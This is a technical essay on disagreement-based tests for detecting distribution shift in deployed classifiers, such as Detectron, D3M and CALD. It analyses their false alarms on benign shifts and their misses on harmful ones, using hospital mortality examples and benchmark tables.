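With samples of 100 heart patients, black box shift detection matched Detectron, which already detected the shift in every sample of 50. D3M detected it in 93% of samples of 100 at its more lenient level. An operator who can wait for 100 patients and only wants to know whether something has changed could use black box shift detection instead. It avoids retraining and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

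## Do the tests stay silent when a shift is harmless?

The three benchmarks contain only harmful shifts, so they can't show how often a test raises an alarm when the inputs have changed but the model still works. Calibration can't show this either, because it limits false alarms only when the inputs haven't shifted.

Under a benign shift, the disagreement rate may exceed the threshold every time or never, whatever significance level the operator chose. Only a proof or experiments on benign shifts can show that a test stays silent.

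### What D3M's false alarm theorem covers

Nguyen and colleagues prove a result about the ideal version of D3M. This version searches the good models, meaning those with source error no higher than f's, for the one that disagrees with f most. The proof applies to shifts they call non-deteriorating, meaning that no good model disagrees with f more often on the target than on the source.

This definition doesn't include the accuracy of f. In the invented hospital, for example, the night shift leaves the accuracy of f unchanged but counts as deteriorating if the class contains every rule on both features. The ideal test would then flag it, given enough patients.

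For non-deteriorating shifts, a corollary of the theorem gives the bound

false alarm rate ≤ α + (1 − α) · C · exp(−nε₀² + d),

where α is the significance level, n the number of labeled source examples, d the VC dimension of the model class and C a constant. ε₀ is a safety margin: the search accepts a model only if its error on the n examples is at least ε₀ below the permitted source error. The size of the target sample doesn't appear in the bound.

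The two terms correspond to two ways the test can raise a false alarm. First, the search may return a model that has low error on the n examples but too high an error on the source as a whole. The exponential term limits the probability of this. Second, a model with low error on the source may still disagree with f more often than the threshold allows. This is supposed to happen with probability at most α.

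The exponential is small only if there are many examples relative to the size of the class. With n = 50,000 and ε₀ = 0.05, nε₀² is 125. Linear classifiers on nine features have a VC dimension d of 10, so the exponential is e⁻¹¹⁵, which is negligible. A large image network could have a VC dimension of 1,000,000, which makes the exponential e⁹⁹⁹⁸⁷⁵ and the bound useless, since it is far above 100%. A larger margin wouldn't help, because ε₀ is at most 1, which limits nε₀² to 50,000. With a margin of 0.05, the network would need more than 400 million labeled examples. Nguyen and colleagues point to linear models and forests as the practical cases for the guarantee.

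The first term has a different problem, which affects small classes too. Suppose that 25 good models all contradict f on the same 4% of source inputs, but that each contradicts f on a different 4% of target inputs. No model contradicts f more often on the target, so the shift is non-deteriorating. In a sample of 50 source inputs, the models produce five or more contradictions 4.9% of the time, so a test at the 5% level can use five as its threshold. In a sample of 50 target inputs, at least one of the 25 models reaches five contradictions about 78% of the time. The search picks that model, so the test raises false alarms at that rate instead of 5%.

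The proof mistakenly uses an upper bound on the calibration threshold where it needs a lower bound. The theorem's conclusion still holds if the highest disagreement rate among good models is clearly lower on the target than on the source. The false alarm rate then falls below α once the target sample is large enough.

The practical version of D3M mostly measures the network's uncertainty, so whether it raises an alarm depends on whether that uncertainty has increased.

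### The hospital study

Nguyen and colleagues' 14-day mortality data cover over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The deployed model uses about 900 features, including diagnoses, age, and laboratory results and vital signs from the first 48 hours after admission. Each test used a sample of 200 patients.

The first experiment uses the half-years from 2018 to 2021, when performance hardly fell, so any alarm is false. The death rate varied between 2.95% and 4.50%, so a sample contained about six to nine deaths on average. Nguyen and colleagues plot the alarm rates without giving figures, and describe D3M's rate as low compared with the other tests' rates.

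The second uses the harmful age shift. The model had learned only from patients aged 18 to 52, and they replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and finally all of the test patients with people over 85. They report that every test flagged these shifts and that D3M's detection rates were close to the best.

The age experiment reveals little about whether the tests are sensitive to harm. Age is one of the features, so any test that compares inputs should detect that the patients are decades older. The death rate is 0.82% in the youngest group and 7.82% in the oldest, so even a model that always predicts survival would be wrong almost ten times as often in the oldest group.

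The half-year experiment is more informative, because D3M raised fewer alarms than tests that respond to any change. But the experiment covers only one kind of benign shift, and the comparison may favor D3M. Nguyen and colleagues again excluded runs in which D3M raised too many false alarms on source data, and they don't describe a similar check for the other tests. The significance level is also unclear, because the text gives 10% for all experiments but the captions for the hospital results give 5%.

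### Measuring the cost of contradiction

*When to Trust a PFN*, whose lead author also developed D3M, makes a wider comparison. A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a neural network trained once, on millions of artificial tables. Given a table of labeled examples and some new rows, it predicts the labels of the new rows without further training. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues studied two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL.

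Their test, CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), needs a second set of labeled source examples, the anchor set. It works as follows:

1. Record the network's predictions for a batch of 128 new inputs.
2. Train the decoder, the small final part of the network, for 50 steps. The training loss is the cross-entropy on the anchor set plus the disagreement cross-entropy on the new inputs, with equal weight.
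3. Record the cross-entropy on the anchor set at the end. This is the anchor loss.
4. Before deployment, carry out steps 1 to 3 on 50 batches of source data, resetting the decoder each time.
5. Raise an alarm if the anchor loss for the new batch is below the 5th percentile of the 50 source values.

CALD uses Detectron's disagreement loss and, like Detectron, compares the result with calibration runs. Detectron limits how much accuracy a CDC may lose on source data and counts the contradictions, whereas CALD applies the same pressure to contradict in every run and measures how much this interferes with learning the anchor set. A low anchor loss means that contradicting interfered little with that learning.

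The reason lies in the gradients, the directions in which a small change of the decoder raises each loss fastest. Let a be the gradient of the anchor loss, e the gradient of the disagreement loss and η the step size. One training step changes the anchor loss by approximately

−η (‖a‖² + a · e).

The two goals conflict on source inputs, where a · e is negative, so the anchor loss falls more slowly or even rises. On inputs far from the source, a · e is close to zero and the anchor loss falls unimpeded. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues state this as a theorem, but its condition failed on all ten datasets where they estimated it. When they measured the gradients during training, a · e was higher on shifted inputs than on source inputs in nine of the ten datasets.

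They also prove that with 50 calibration runs, the false alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. Like Detectron's calibration, this guarantee holds only when nothing has shifted. It also requires a training speed chosen in advance, whereas for their main results they chose the speed for each dataset using known shifted data. A fixed speed gave similar results on average.

### Seven benign shifts and seven harmful ones

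Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues call a shift harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 percentage points. This figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray by chance. If two accuracies each come from N examples, chance alone produces an apparent fall larger than

√(ln(1/δ) / N)

with a probability of at most δ. For N = 1,280 and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.048.

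The rule tests whether a fall is detectable, not whether it matters. With N = 10,000, the limit would be 1.7 points, and four of the seven benign shifts would count as harmful if the measured falls stayed the same. A hospital might consider a fall of 4.5 points serious.

They tested CALD and 15 other detectors on 14 datasets. Other networks first converted the images and texts into features that a PFN can use. The next table averages the alarm rates over the seven benign and the seven harmful datasets.

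| Detector | What it measures | Alarms on benign shifts | Alarms on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | highest class probability | 55% | 95% |
| Entropy | spread of the probabilities | 58% | 96% |
| Energy | overall level of the raw scores | 70% | 88% |
| Mahalanobis | distance from the source classes | 87% | 64% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, corrected for shared features | 39% | 65% |
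| KNN | distance to the nearest source inputs | 86% | 86% |
| ViM | features and raw scores combined | 64% | 53% |
| Black box shift detection | output probabilities | 53% | 88% |
| Black box shift detection | internal features | 63% | 90% |
| Deep kernel MMD | learned distance between samples | 83% | 94% |
| H-divergence | loss on a mixture of samples | 91% | 89% |
| GradNorm | size of a gradient | 58% | 86% |
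| GradOrth | direction of a gradient | 36% | 76% |
| GAIA-Z (seven datasets only) | abnormal gradients | 77% | 50% |
| WeiPer | scores under changed weights | 59% | 50% |
| CALD on TabPFN | cost of contradiction | 53% | 77% |
| CALD on TabICL | cost of contradiction | 43% | 95% |

Every detector's false alarm rate under benign shift is well above 5%. Deep kernel MMD and H-divergence detect most harmful shifts, but they also flag most benign ones. CALD has the best combination of detection and false alarm rates on TabICL, but on TabPFN, GradOrth detects about as many harmful shifts as CALD with far fewer false alarms.

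The results for single datasets vary widely. The table gives alarm rates in percent, with the benign shifts first.

| Dataset | Fall in accuracy (points) | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | MSP | Deep kernel MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | −9.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Diabetes readmission | −2.3 | 92 | 100 | 36 | 100 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.5 | 8 | 13 | 22 | 34 |
| Credit default | 2.8 | 100 | 24 | 45 | 100 |
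| Folktables (incomes) | 3.1 | 2 | 58 | 47 | 100 |
| Bank marketing | 4.4 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CelebA (faces) | 4.5 | 73 | 3 | 37 | 46 |
| CivilComments | 7.4 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 91 |
| Camelyon17 | 8.9 | 19 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Waterbirds | 11.6 | 46 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.4 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 68 |
| UCI Heart Disease | 15.6 | 71 | 71 | 74 | 100 |
| PACS (photographs and drawings) | 27.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
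| Covertype (forests) | 83.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

CALD's advantage over MSP, which needs no training, comes entirely from the Adult dataset. Without it, the average false alarm rate is 50% for CALD on TabICL and 48% for MSP, and they detect harmful shifts equally well. On Adult, accuracy rose by 9.4 points. The new inputs were probably harder to contradict, and CALD doesn't raise an alarm for a change in that direction. If the network's confidence rose too, a test that responded only to falling confidence would also have raised no alarm.

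Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues present CALD's trade-off as the best among the methods they compared, but they often quote whichever of its two versions did better on a dataset. An operator doesn't know in advance which version will do better. On the credit default dataset, for example, the false alarm rate was 24% with TabICL and 100% with TabPFN.

They attribute the remaining false alarms to the anchor loss, which, like a two-sample statistic, also responds to changes outside the region where the model errs. They show this effect by moving artificial two-dimensional data along the boundary between the classes, which doesn't reduce accuracy. CALD could hardly distinguish the new inputs from source inputs after a move of 0.7 standard deviations, but it raised alarms at 2.1 and 7.1. After a long move, the source data no longer determine where the boundary runs, so the network becomes easy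 to contradict even though it is still right.

The study doesn't include Detectron or D3M, because both would require training a task-specific model. It shows that a closely related test can raise an alarm almost every time on a benign shift, even though its calibration works when nothing has shifted. Detectron's limit on lost accuracy might lead to fewer such alarms, but only an experiment on benign shifts could confirm that.

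### The same photographs as a benign shift

Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the operator wants to detect. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. They treat CIFAR-10.1 as a benign shift because nobody has tampered with the photographs, so they count any alarm on it as false. Their two statistics, one for the spread of the network's internal features and one for how those features respond to random noise, flagged 9.75% and 7.77% of samples of 50 images.

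Ginsberg and colleagues treat the same photographs as a harmful shift and count Detectron's alarms on them as successes. Accuracy falls by 10 points on these photographs, so this is the right choice for an operator who cares about accuracy, unless they can tolerate a drop of 10 points or more. The alarms would be a nuisance to an operator who wants to catch attackers.

Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing the null hypothesis of no shift with one that permits small shifts. When they raised their thresholds until only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 samples caused an alarm, their two statistics still detected 99.9% and 99.6% of samples with altered images.

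An operator could calibrate a disagreement test in a similar way. A hospital with labels for past half-years could expand the calibration runs with samples from periods when the model kept its accuracy. This would raise the threshold to allow for ordinary changes between half-years, but the test would then miss more harmful shifts, and a new kind of benign shift could still cause alarms. The approach works well for Zhou and colleagues because the attacks differ far more from ordinary images than CIFAR-10.1 does. But benign and harmful shifts may produce similar disagreement rates, and then no threshold separates them.

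### Discounting disagreement where the data overlap

Another way to avoid unnecessary disagreement is to change how the second classifier is trained. Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound relies on a critic, a classifier trained to agree with f on the source and disagree with it on the target, with equal weight on both. Mishra and Liu (2025) point out in *ODD* that these goals conflict where source and target overlap, because the critic has to agree and disagree with f on the same kind of input. They argue that f should do no worse on target inputs in the overlap than on source inputs there, so disagreement in this region makes the bound too pessimistic.

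Their solution is to also train a domain classifier and multiply the disagreement loss for each target input by the classifier's estimated probability that the input comes from the target. The agreement loss on the source stays the same, so the critic tends to agree with f where the source and target overlap.

The effect is easy to calculate for two classes, equally large samples and a perfect domain classifier. If an input is r times as common in the target as in the source, its weight is r/(1 + r). Without the weight, contradicting f improves the critic's objective when r is above 1. With the weight, r · r/(1 + r) must be above 1, so r must be above 1.62. The weight therefore prevents contradictions on inputs that have become only slightly more common. It doesn't prevent them in the night shift, where r is 2.33 for night arrivals, if the critic can treat those patients separately. The weight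 depends on r, not on whether f classifies the input correctly.

On collections of images and online comments, the discount reduced the average gap between the predicted limit on accuracy and the true accuracy from 15.3 to 11.9 percentage points. But the share of limits that were correct fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. These figures are for critics that use the model's raw scores, and exclude models trained to make source and target look alike. Mishra and Liu estimate accuracy and don't measure false alarms, so it's unclear how much the discount would help a hypothesis test.

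Detectron needs it less because its weighting rule already favors agreement wherever the source data are dense. CALD weights the two losses equally, and its test measures the competition between them.

### Who bears the cost of a false alarm?

If benign shifts are common, even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one shift in ten is harmful, and that a test flags 95% of harmful shifts and 43% of benign ones, the average rates for CALD on TabICL. Among 1,000 shifts, it raises 95 correct alarms and about 383 false ones, so four alarms in five are false.

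A false alarm can harm people whom the training data left out. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, and Detectron quickly raised an alarm on photographs of people with darker skin. They also imagine a model from hospital A that Detectron accepts for hospitals B and C but not for hospital D. The alarm protects hospital D's patients if the model would have failed there, but they may receive worse care because of it if the model would have worked.

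An operator can't tell from the alarm alone which of these cases applies, but often can with a small number of labels. With 100 labeled photographs from the new group, the operator can estimate the model's error rate to within about 10 percentage points, and more precisely if errors are rare. Ginsberg and colleagues warn developers not to use the test as an excuse to avoid collecting more diverse training data, which is the main remedy.

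## When do the tests miss a harmful shift?

A missed shift is harder to notice than a false alarm, because nothing prompts the operator to collect labels. Faulty training can cause misses, for example if it runs until disagreement reaches 100% everywhere or uses one of the losses that Marchant and colleagues proved inconsistent. Most of the misses below would still happen even if training worked perfectly.

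### Model classes that are too simple

A disagreement test can only find contradictions that its model class can express. Ginsberg and colleagues' quadratic-boundary example also includes a linear class, which is too simple, and a second target farther from the training points. The table shows whether classifiers that fit the training points can disagree on each target.

| Model class | Near target | Far target |
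|---|---|---|
| Linear | no | no |
| Quadratic | no | yes |
| Polynomials of degree 3 or more | yes | yes |

The quadratic class contains the true rule, so agreement on the near target is good evidence that f is correct there. Linear classifiers can't represent the true rule's curve, so they agree with one another on both targets, and the test doesn't flag a shift even where they are all wrong.

Ginsberg adds that experts with good reason to believe the true rule is linear would be right not to worry about either target.

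Ginsberg and colleagues consider missed shifts unavoidable when the model class is too simple, but they argue that such a model will often perform poorly on source data too, so developers are unlikely to deploy it. They consider the problem less serious for large neural networks, which can express very complicated rules.

The reply works only if the source contains enough of the cases that the simple model gets wrong. In the invented hospital, suppose the model class contains only rules that predict death above a single temperature cutoff. The best such rule, f, is correct for 98% of source patients, so developers might well deploy it. When the cold shift raises f's error rate from 2% to 8%, no accurate rule in the class contradicts f on the cold patients. Detectron's tolerance of 5 points allows g to lower the cutoff and contradict f on mild fevers, but this doesn't help because mild fevers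 haven't become more common.

The obvious remedy is to choose the second classifier from a richer class than f's, but this causes more alarms on harmless shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg measured a similar trade-off for their error bounds. Restricting the critic to the scores that f outputs made the bounds tighter, and they remained valid. But when they let the critic use fewer and fewer of the main directions of variation in f's internal features, the bounds kept shrinking until they fell below the true error.

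A flexible network can also have this problem if the test retrains only a small part of it. CALD retrains only the decoder, and it detected the new hospital in the lymph-node images far more often with TabICL than with TabPFN. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues suspect that TabPFN's decoder, which is roughly a tenth the size of TabICL's, is too small to separate subtle changes in subgroups. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

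Training on a small batch barely changes some models' predictions. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (2026) describes a test that flips the model's predicted labels on new data, trains a copy of an ensemble on the flipped labels, and measures how often the copy's members disagree with one another. The test did well with ensembles of small neural networks, but it did poorly on nearly all data streams when the ensembles were made of decision trees that learn as data arrives. One plausible reason is that such a tree predicts the majority label among all the inputs that have reached a leaf. If 900 of 1,000 earlier inputs at a leaf had the same label, 50 new ones with the opposite label don't change the prediction. Detectron trains its boosted trees from scratch in every run, which may be why they worked well on the heart-disease records.

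### Good models that already disagree on the source

Even with a rich enough class, a test can miss a harmful shift if the accurate models in that class disagree widely on the source, because further disagreement on the target is then hard to detect. The theory of D3M shows when this happens. As before, ε_f is the source error of f, ε_p and ε_q are the highest rates at which any equally good model disagrees with f on the source and target, and ξ is the largest rise in disagreement from source to target for any one of these models.

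Nguyen and colleagues prove a detection theorem for the ideal version of D3M. If ε_q is above ε_p, the test detects the shift with probability at least

(1 − β) · (1 − C · exp(−nε₀² + d)),

provided that the number of target inputs, m, is at least of the order of

((1 + √δ) / (ξ − 2ε_f))² · (d_p + ln(1/β)).

Here β is the permitted share of misses, d_p is the VC dimension of the set of good models, and δ is (d_p + ln(1/α)) / (d_p + ln(1/β)), which equals 1 when β equals the significance level α. The exponential term is the same as in the false alarm theorem.

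The tests need more target inputs as ξ − 2ε_f shrinks. If ξ is 30 points, this difference is 26 points for a model with a source error of 2%, but only 10 points for one with a source error of 10%. Because the formula squares the difference, the less accurate model needs almost seven times as many target inputs. It may need even more, because a higher error limit admits more models and can therefore raise d_p.

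The formula makes sense only if ξ is above 2ε_f. Below that, a negative term becomes positive when squared, and the formula can give a sample size that is far too small. The proof first derives a version with ε_q − ε_p in the denominator, which doesn't have this problem. The restriction on ξ is severe for inaccurate models. D3M's heart disease network is wrong about 24% of source patients, so the formula applies only if some good model's disagreement rises by more than 48 percentage points.

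The theorem also assumes that the search can use every good model, but the search accepts only models whose measured source error is at least ε₀ below that of f. It may therefore exclude the model that would reveal the shift.

#### A shift that more data cannot reveal

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that if ε_q is no larger than ε_p, the ideal test's power is of the order of its false alarm rate, however much data is collected. This holds even if a good model disagrees with f more often on the target.

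For example, take the earlier threshold class, with source inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and f's cutoff at 0.55 instead of the correct 0.50. The good models are those with cutoffs from 0.45 to 0.55. In a new target, 8% of inputs lie between 0.50 and 0.55 and 1% between 0.45 and 0.50, spread evenly within each range.

| Cutoff of the second model | Disagreement on source | Disagreement on target |
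|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the true rule) | 5% | 8% |
| 0.45 | 10% | 9% |

The error rate of f rises from 5% to 8%, and the true rule's disagreement with f rises by the same 3 points. But the search for maximum disagreement always picks the cutoff at 0.45, which contradicts f wherever any other good cutoff does. That cutoff's disagreement with f falls from 10% to 9%. With 50 inputs and an alarm threshold of ten contradictions, the test raises an alarm on 2.5% of source samples and 1.3% of target samples. With 1,000 inputs and a threshold that gives a false alarm rate of about 4%, it detects the shift about 0.2% of the time.

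The theorem is less reliable when ε_q and ε_p are equal or nearly equal, because its proof compares upper bounds on the rates rather than the rates themselves. If many models can each contradict f on a different part of the target, one of them will often have an unusually high rate of contradiction by chance, and the test may still raise an alarm.

A more accurate deployed model limits the damage from such misses. The inequality ε_q − ε_p ≥ ξ − 2ε_f implies that ξ ≤ 2ε_f whenever ε_q ≤ ε_p. If the true rule is among the good models, such a shift therefore raises the error rate of f by at most twice its source error, or 2 percentage points for a model with 1% source error. In the example, moving the cutoff of f from 0.55 to 0.51 reduces the missed harm from 3 points to 0.6, although the test still doesn't detect it.

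Greater accuracy can also make a shift detectable. Nguyen and colleagues sketch a case in which f fits the source so well that no equally good model disagrees with it on the source. Then ε_p is 0, so any disagreement on the target exceeds ε_p.

Another remedy is to measure the same second model's disagreement rate on both source and target. In the example, the operator would compare the true rule's 8% on target with its 5% on source. If the operator already had this model and knew its source rate precisely, about 380 fresh target inputs would be enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. But a model found after deployment has to be measured on source data, and D3M was designed to work without that data.

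Detectron is less prone to this failure because its loss prioritizes correct source labels over contradictions. With plenty of source data and successful training, g would move its cutoff close to 0.50 in both calibration and target runs, and its disagreement rate would rise from 5% to 8%.

### Harm in a small group

Suppose f works for 95% of new patients but fails for a new group that makes up the other 5%. A batch of 50 contains 2.5 patients from this group on average, and about 8% of batches contain none, so no test could detect the group from those batches.

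Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues model partial shifts as mixtures, which makes the effect on disagreement easy to calculate. If a share π of inputs belongs to the new group, and g contradicts f on a share a of source inputs and a share b of the group, then

disagreement in the batch = (1 − π)a + πb.

The rate rises by π(b − a), which is at most π(1 − a). With π = 5%, the rise can't exceed 5 points, and it is smaller if g also contradicts f on many ordinary inputs. The table shows the best case for a batch of 50, in which g contradicts f on every patient in the group. It assumes independent patients, a precisely known source rate and a false alarm rate of at most 5%. The last column gives the batch size needed to detect the group about 80% of the time.

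| Disagreement on source | Disagreement with the group included | Contradictions needed for an alarm | Detection rate | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.9% | 4 | 46% | 120 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 10 | 18% | 310 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 32 | 7% | 2,500 |

The last row matters because Ginsberg and colleagues suggest training until disagreement on source data is around 50%. That amount of training is reasonable when the whole batch has shifted, but it is too much when the harm is limited to a small group. An operator who is mainly worried about small groups should stop earlier.

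Detectron's entropy version may do even worse here. If the entropies of ordinary patients don't change, the other 5% of inputs can move the cumulative distribution of entropies by at most 5 percentage points on average. With a batch of 50, an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level needs a gap of about 19 points to detect a shift.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues tested dilution directly on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. They varied the share of mismatched photographs, which the model often gets wrong. With no shift, CALD's AUC was 0.5, no better than guessing. It rose steadily as the model's accuracy fell and reached 1.0 at the most severe setting. In D3M's hospital study, the smallest share of patients over 85 was 20%, or 40 patients in a batch of 200, so we can infer little from it about groups of two or three.

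#### Testing by subgroup

If the operator knows which group to watch, counting disagreements in that group separately can be far more sensitive than counting them across the whole batch. Suppose g disagrees with f on 10% of source patients from the group, but on all three of the group's patients in a new batch. Without a shift, the probability of this is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Three extra disagreements would hardly be noticeable in the count for the whole batch.

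It is better to train on the whole batch and count the contradictions within each group than to train a separate classifier against three patients, because a flexible model can memorize so few. The calibration runs need the same within-group counts, and their samples should contain as many patients from each group as the new batch does. One set of runs can then serve every group.

Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 groups and an overall level of 5%, a simple correction sets the level for each group at 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration runs instead of 100. In the example, three contradictions out of three would still meet this stricter threshold.

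The method also requires enough source patients from each group, and the group most at risk may be missing from the source. For example, if a model was trained on adults aged 18 to 52, there are no source patients over 85 to calibrate on. If nobody has recorded the characteristic that defines a group, the operator can't count its patients separately.

### Correct labels that change while the inputs stay the same

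Suppose that 4% of the invented hospital's patients have a temperature above 39.5 °C, and a new drug now saves all of them. The deployed model still predicts that they will die, so its error rate rises from 2% to 6%. The patients' records at admission look exactly as they did before.

No test on unlabeled inputs can respond to this change, because its result depends only on the old data, the models, the new inputs and perhaps some random numbers, and the drug has changed none of these. The test therefore raises an alarm exactly as often as it would without the drug. If its false alarm rate is 5%, its power is also 5%, and a better model class or a larger batch can't increase it.

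Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues explicitly exclude concept shift from what CALD can detect. They also exclude pure label shift, inputs outside all known classes, deliberate attacks and engineering errors. These last four often change the inputs, unlike the new drug, so a test may respond to them, but it isn't guaranteed to.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* is more optimistic, suggesting that comparing models with different architectures can reveal some concept shifts because the models may respond differently to the change. But fixed models' predictions depend only on their inputs, so if the input distribution stays the same, the models disagree as often after the change as before it. The comparison can work if one of the models has since been trained on newer labels. The paper notes that such retraining takes weeks to months, and that two models trained on the same biased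 data may both be wrong without disagreeing.

An operator can catch such a shift by obtaining some correct labels. With labels for 150 recent patients, an operator who raises an alarm at seven or more errors would detect the rise in error rate from 2% to 6% about 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. In a hospital that predicts deaths within 14 days, many of these labels arrive two weeks later anyway. The hospital can use a disagreement test while it waits, then switch to the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas once the outcomes are known.

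### Tasks other than classification

A disagreement test for regression has to measure how far apart two models' predictions are. Checking whether the predictions match works for classifiers, which choose a class, but two models that predict a number, such as how many days a patient will stay in the hospital, almost always differ at least slightly.

Ginsberg and colleagues suggest, as future work, training the second model, g, to maximize its error relative to f on the new inputs, using the task's existing measure, such as mean squared error. Squared differences have no upper limit, so one patient could dominate the mean. If g agrees with f about 49 patients and differs by 100 days on the last, the mean squared difference is 200. If it differs by three days on all 50, the mean is only 9, even though this is much stronger evidence that the whole batch is unusual. One solution is to cap each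 difference, and another is to count the patients for whom the predictions differ by more than a tolerance, say two days.

In one respect, the theory is easier for regression. Let f* be the average outcome for patients with the same records. If random variation around this average is equally large in source and target, then

error on Q − error on P = average over Q of (f − f*)² − average over P of (f − f*)².

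In regression, random variation cancels, but in classification it can cause errors that don't show up as disagreement. No model has a lower mean squared error on the source than f*, so f* meets the accuracy limit if the model class contains it. The argument fails if patients with unpredictable outcomes become more common, because error then rises even where f equals f*.

The practical tests from 2025 and 2026 covered here are still limited to classification. D3M and CALD both compare predicted classes, although the networks CALD monitors can also predict numbers. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* covers numerical predictions, but it offers learning algorithms rather than a monitor for an existing model.

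A more basic problem with generated text is defining disagreement. When two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, but two different summaries of the same medical record can both be good. Counting every difference in wording would produce a disagreement rate near 100% on both source and target, so the test needs a rule for when two texts give incompatible answers. This is easy for a yes-or-no question, where the task becomes ordinary classification. For a summary, the operator would need people or another model to compare the meanings, and that model might become less reliable on the new inputs.

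Training the second model to choose different words doesn't solve this. A language model technically performs classification when it picks each word or word fragment from a long list. But with 50,000 options, the disagreement cross-entropy would mainly reward the second model for spreading probability evenly over the list. The replacement loss of Marchant and colleagues would avoid this, but the second model could still satisfy it by replacing a word with a synonym.
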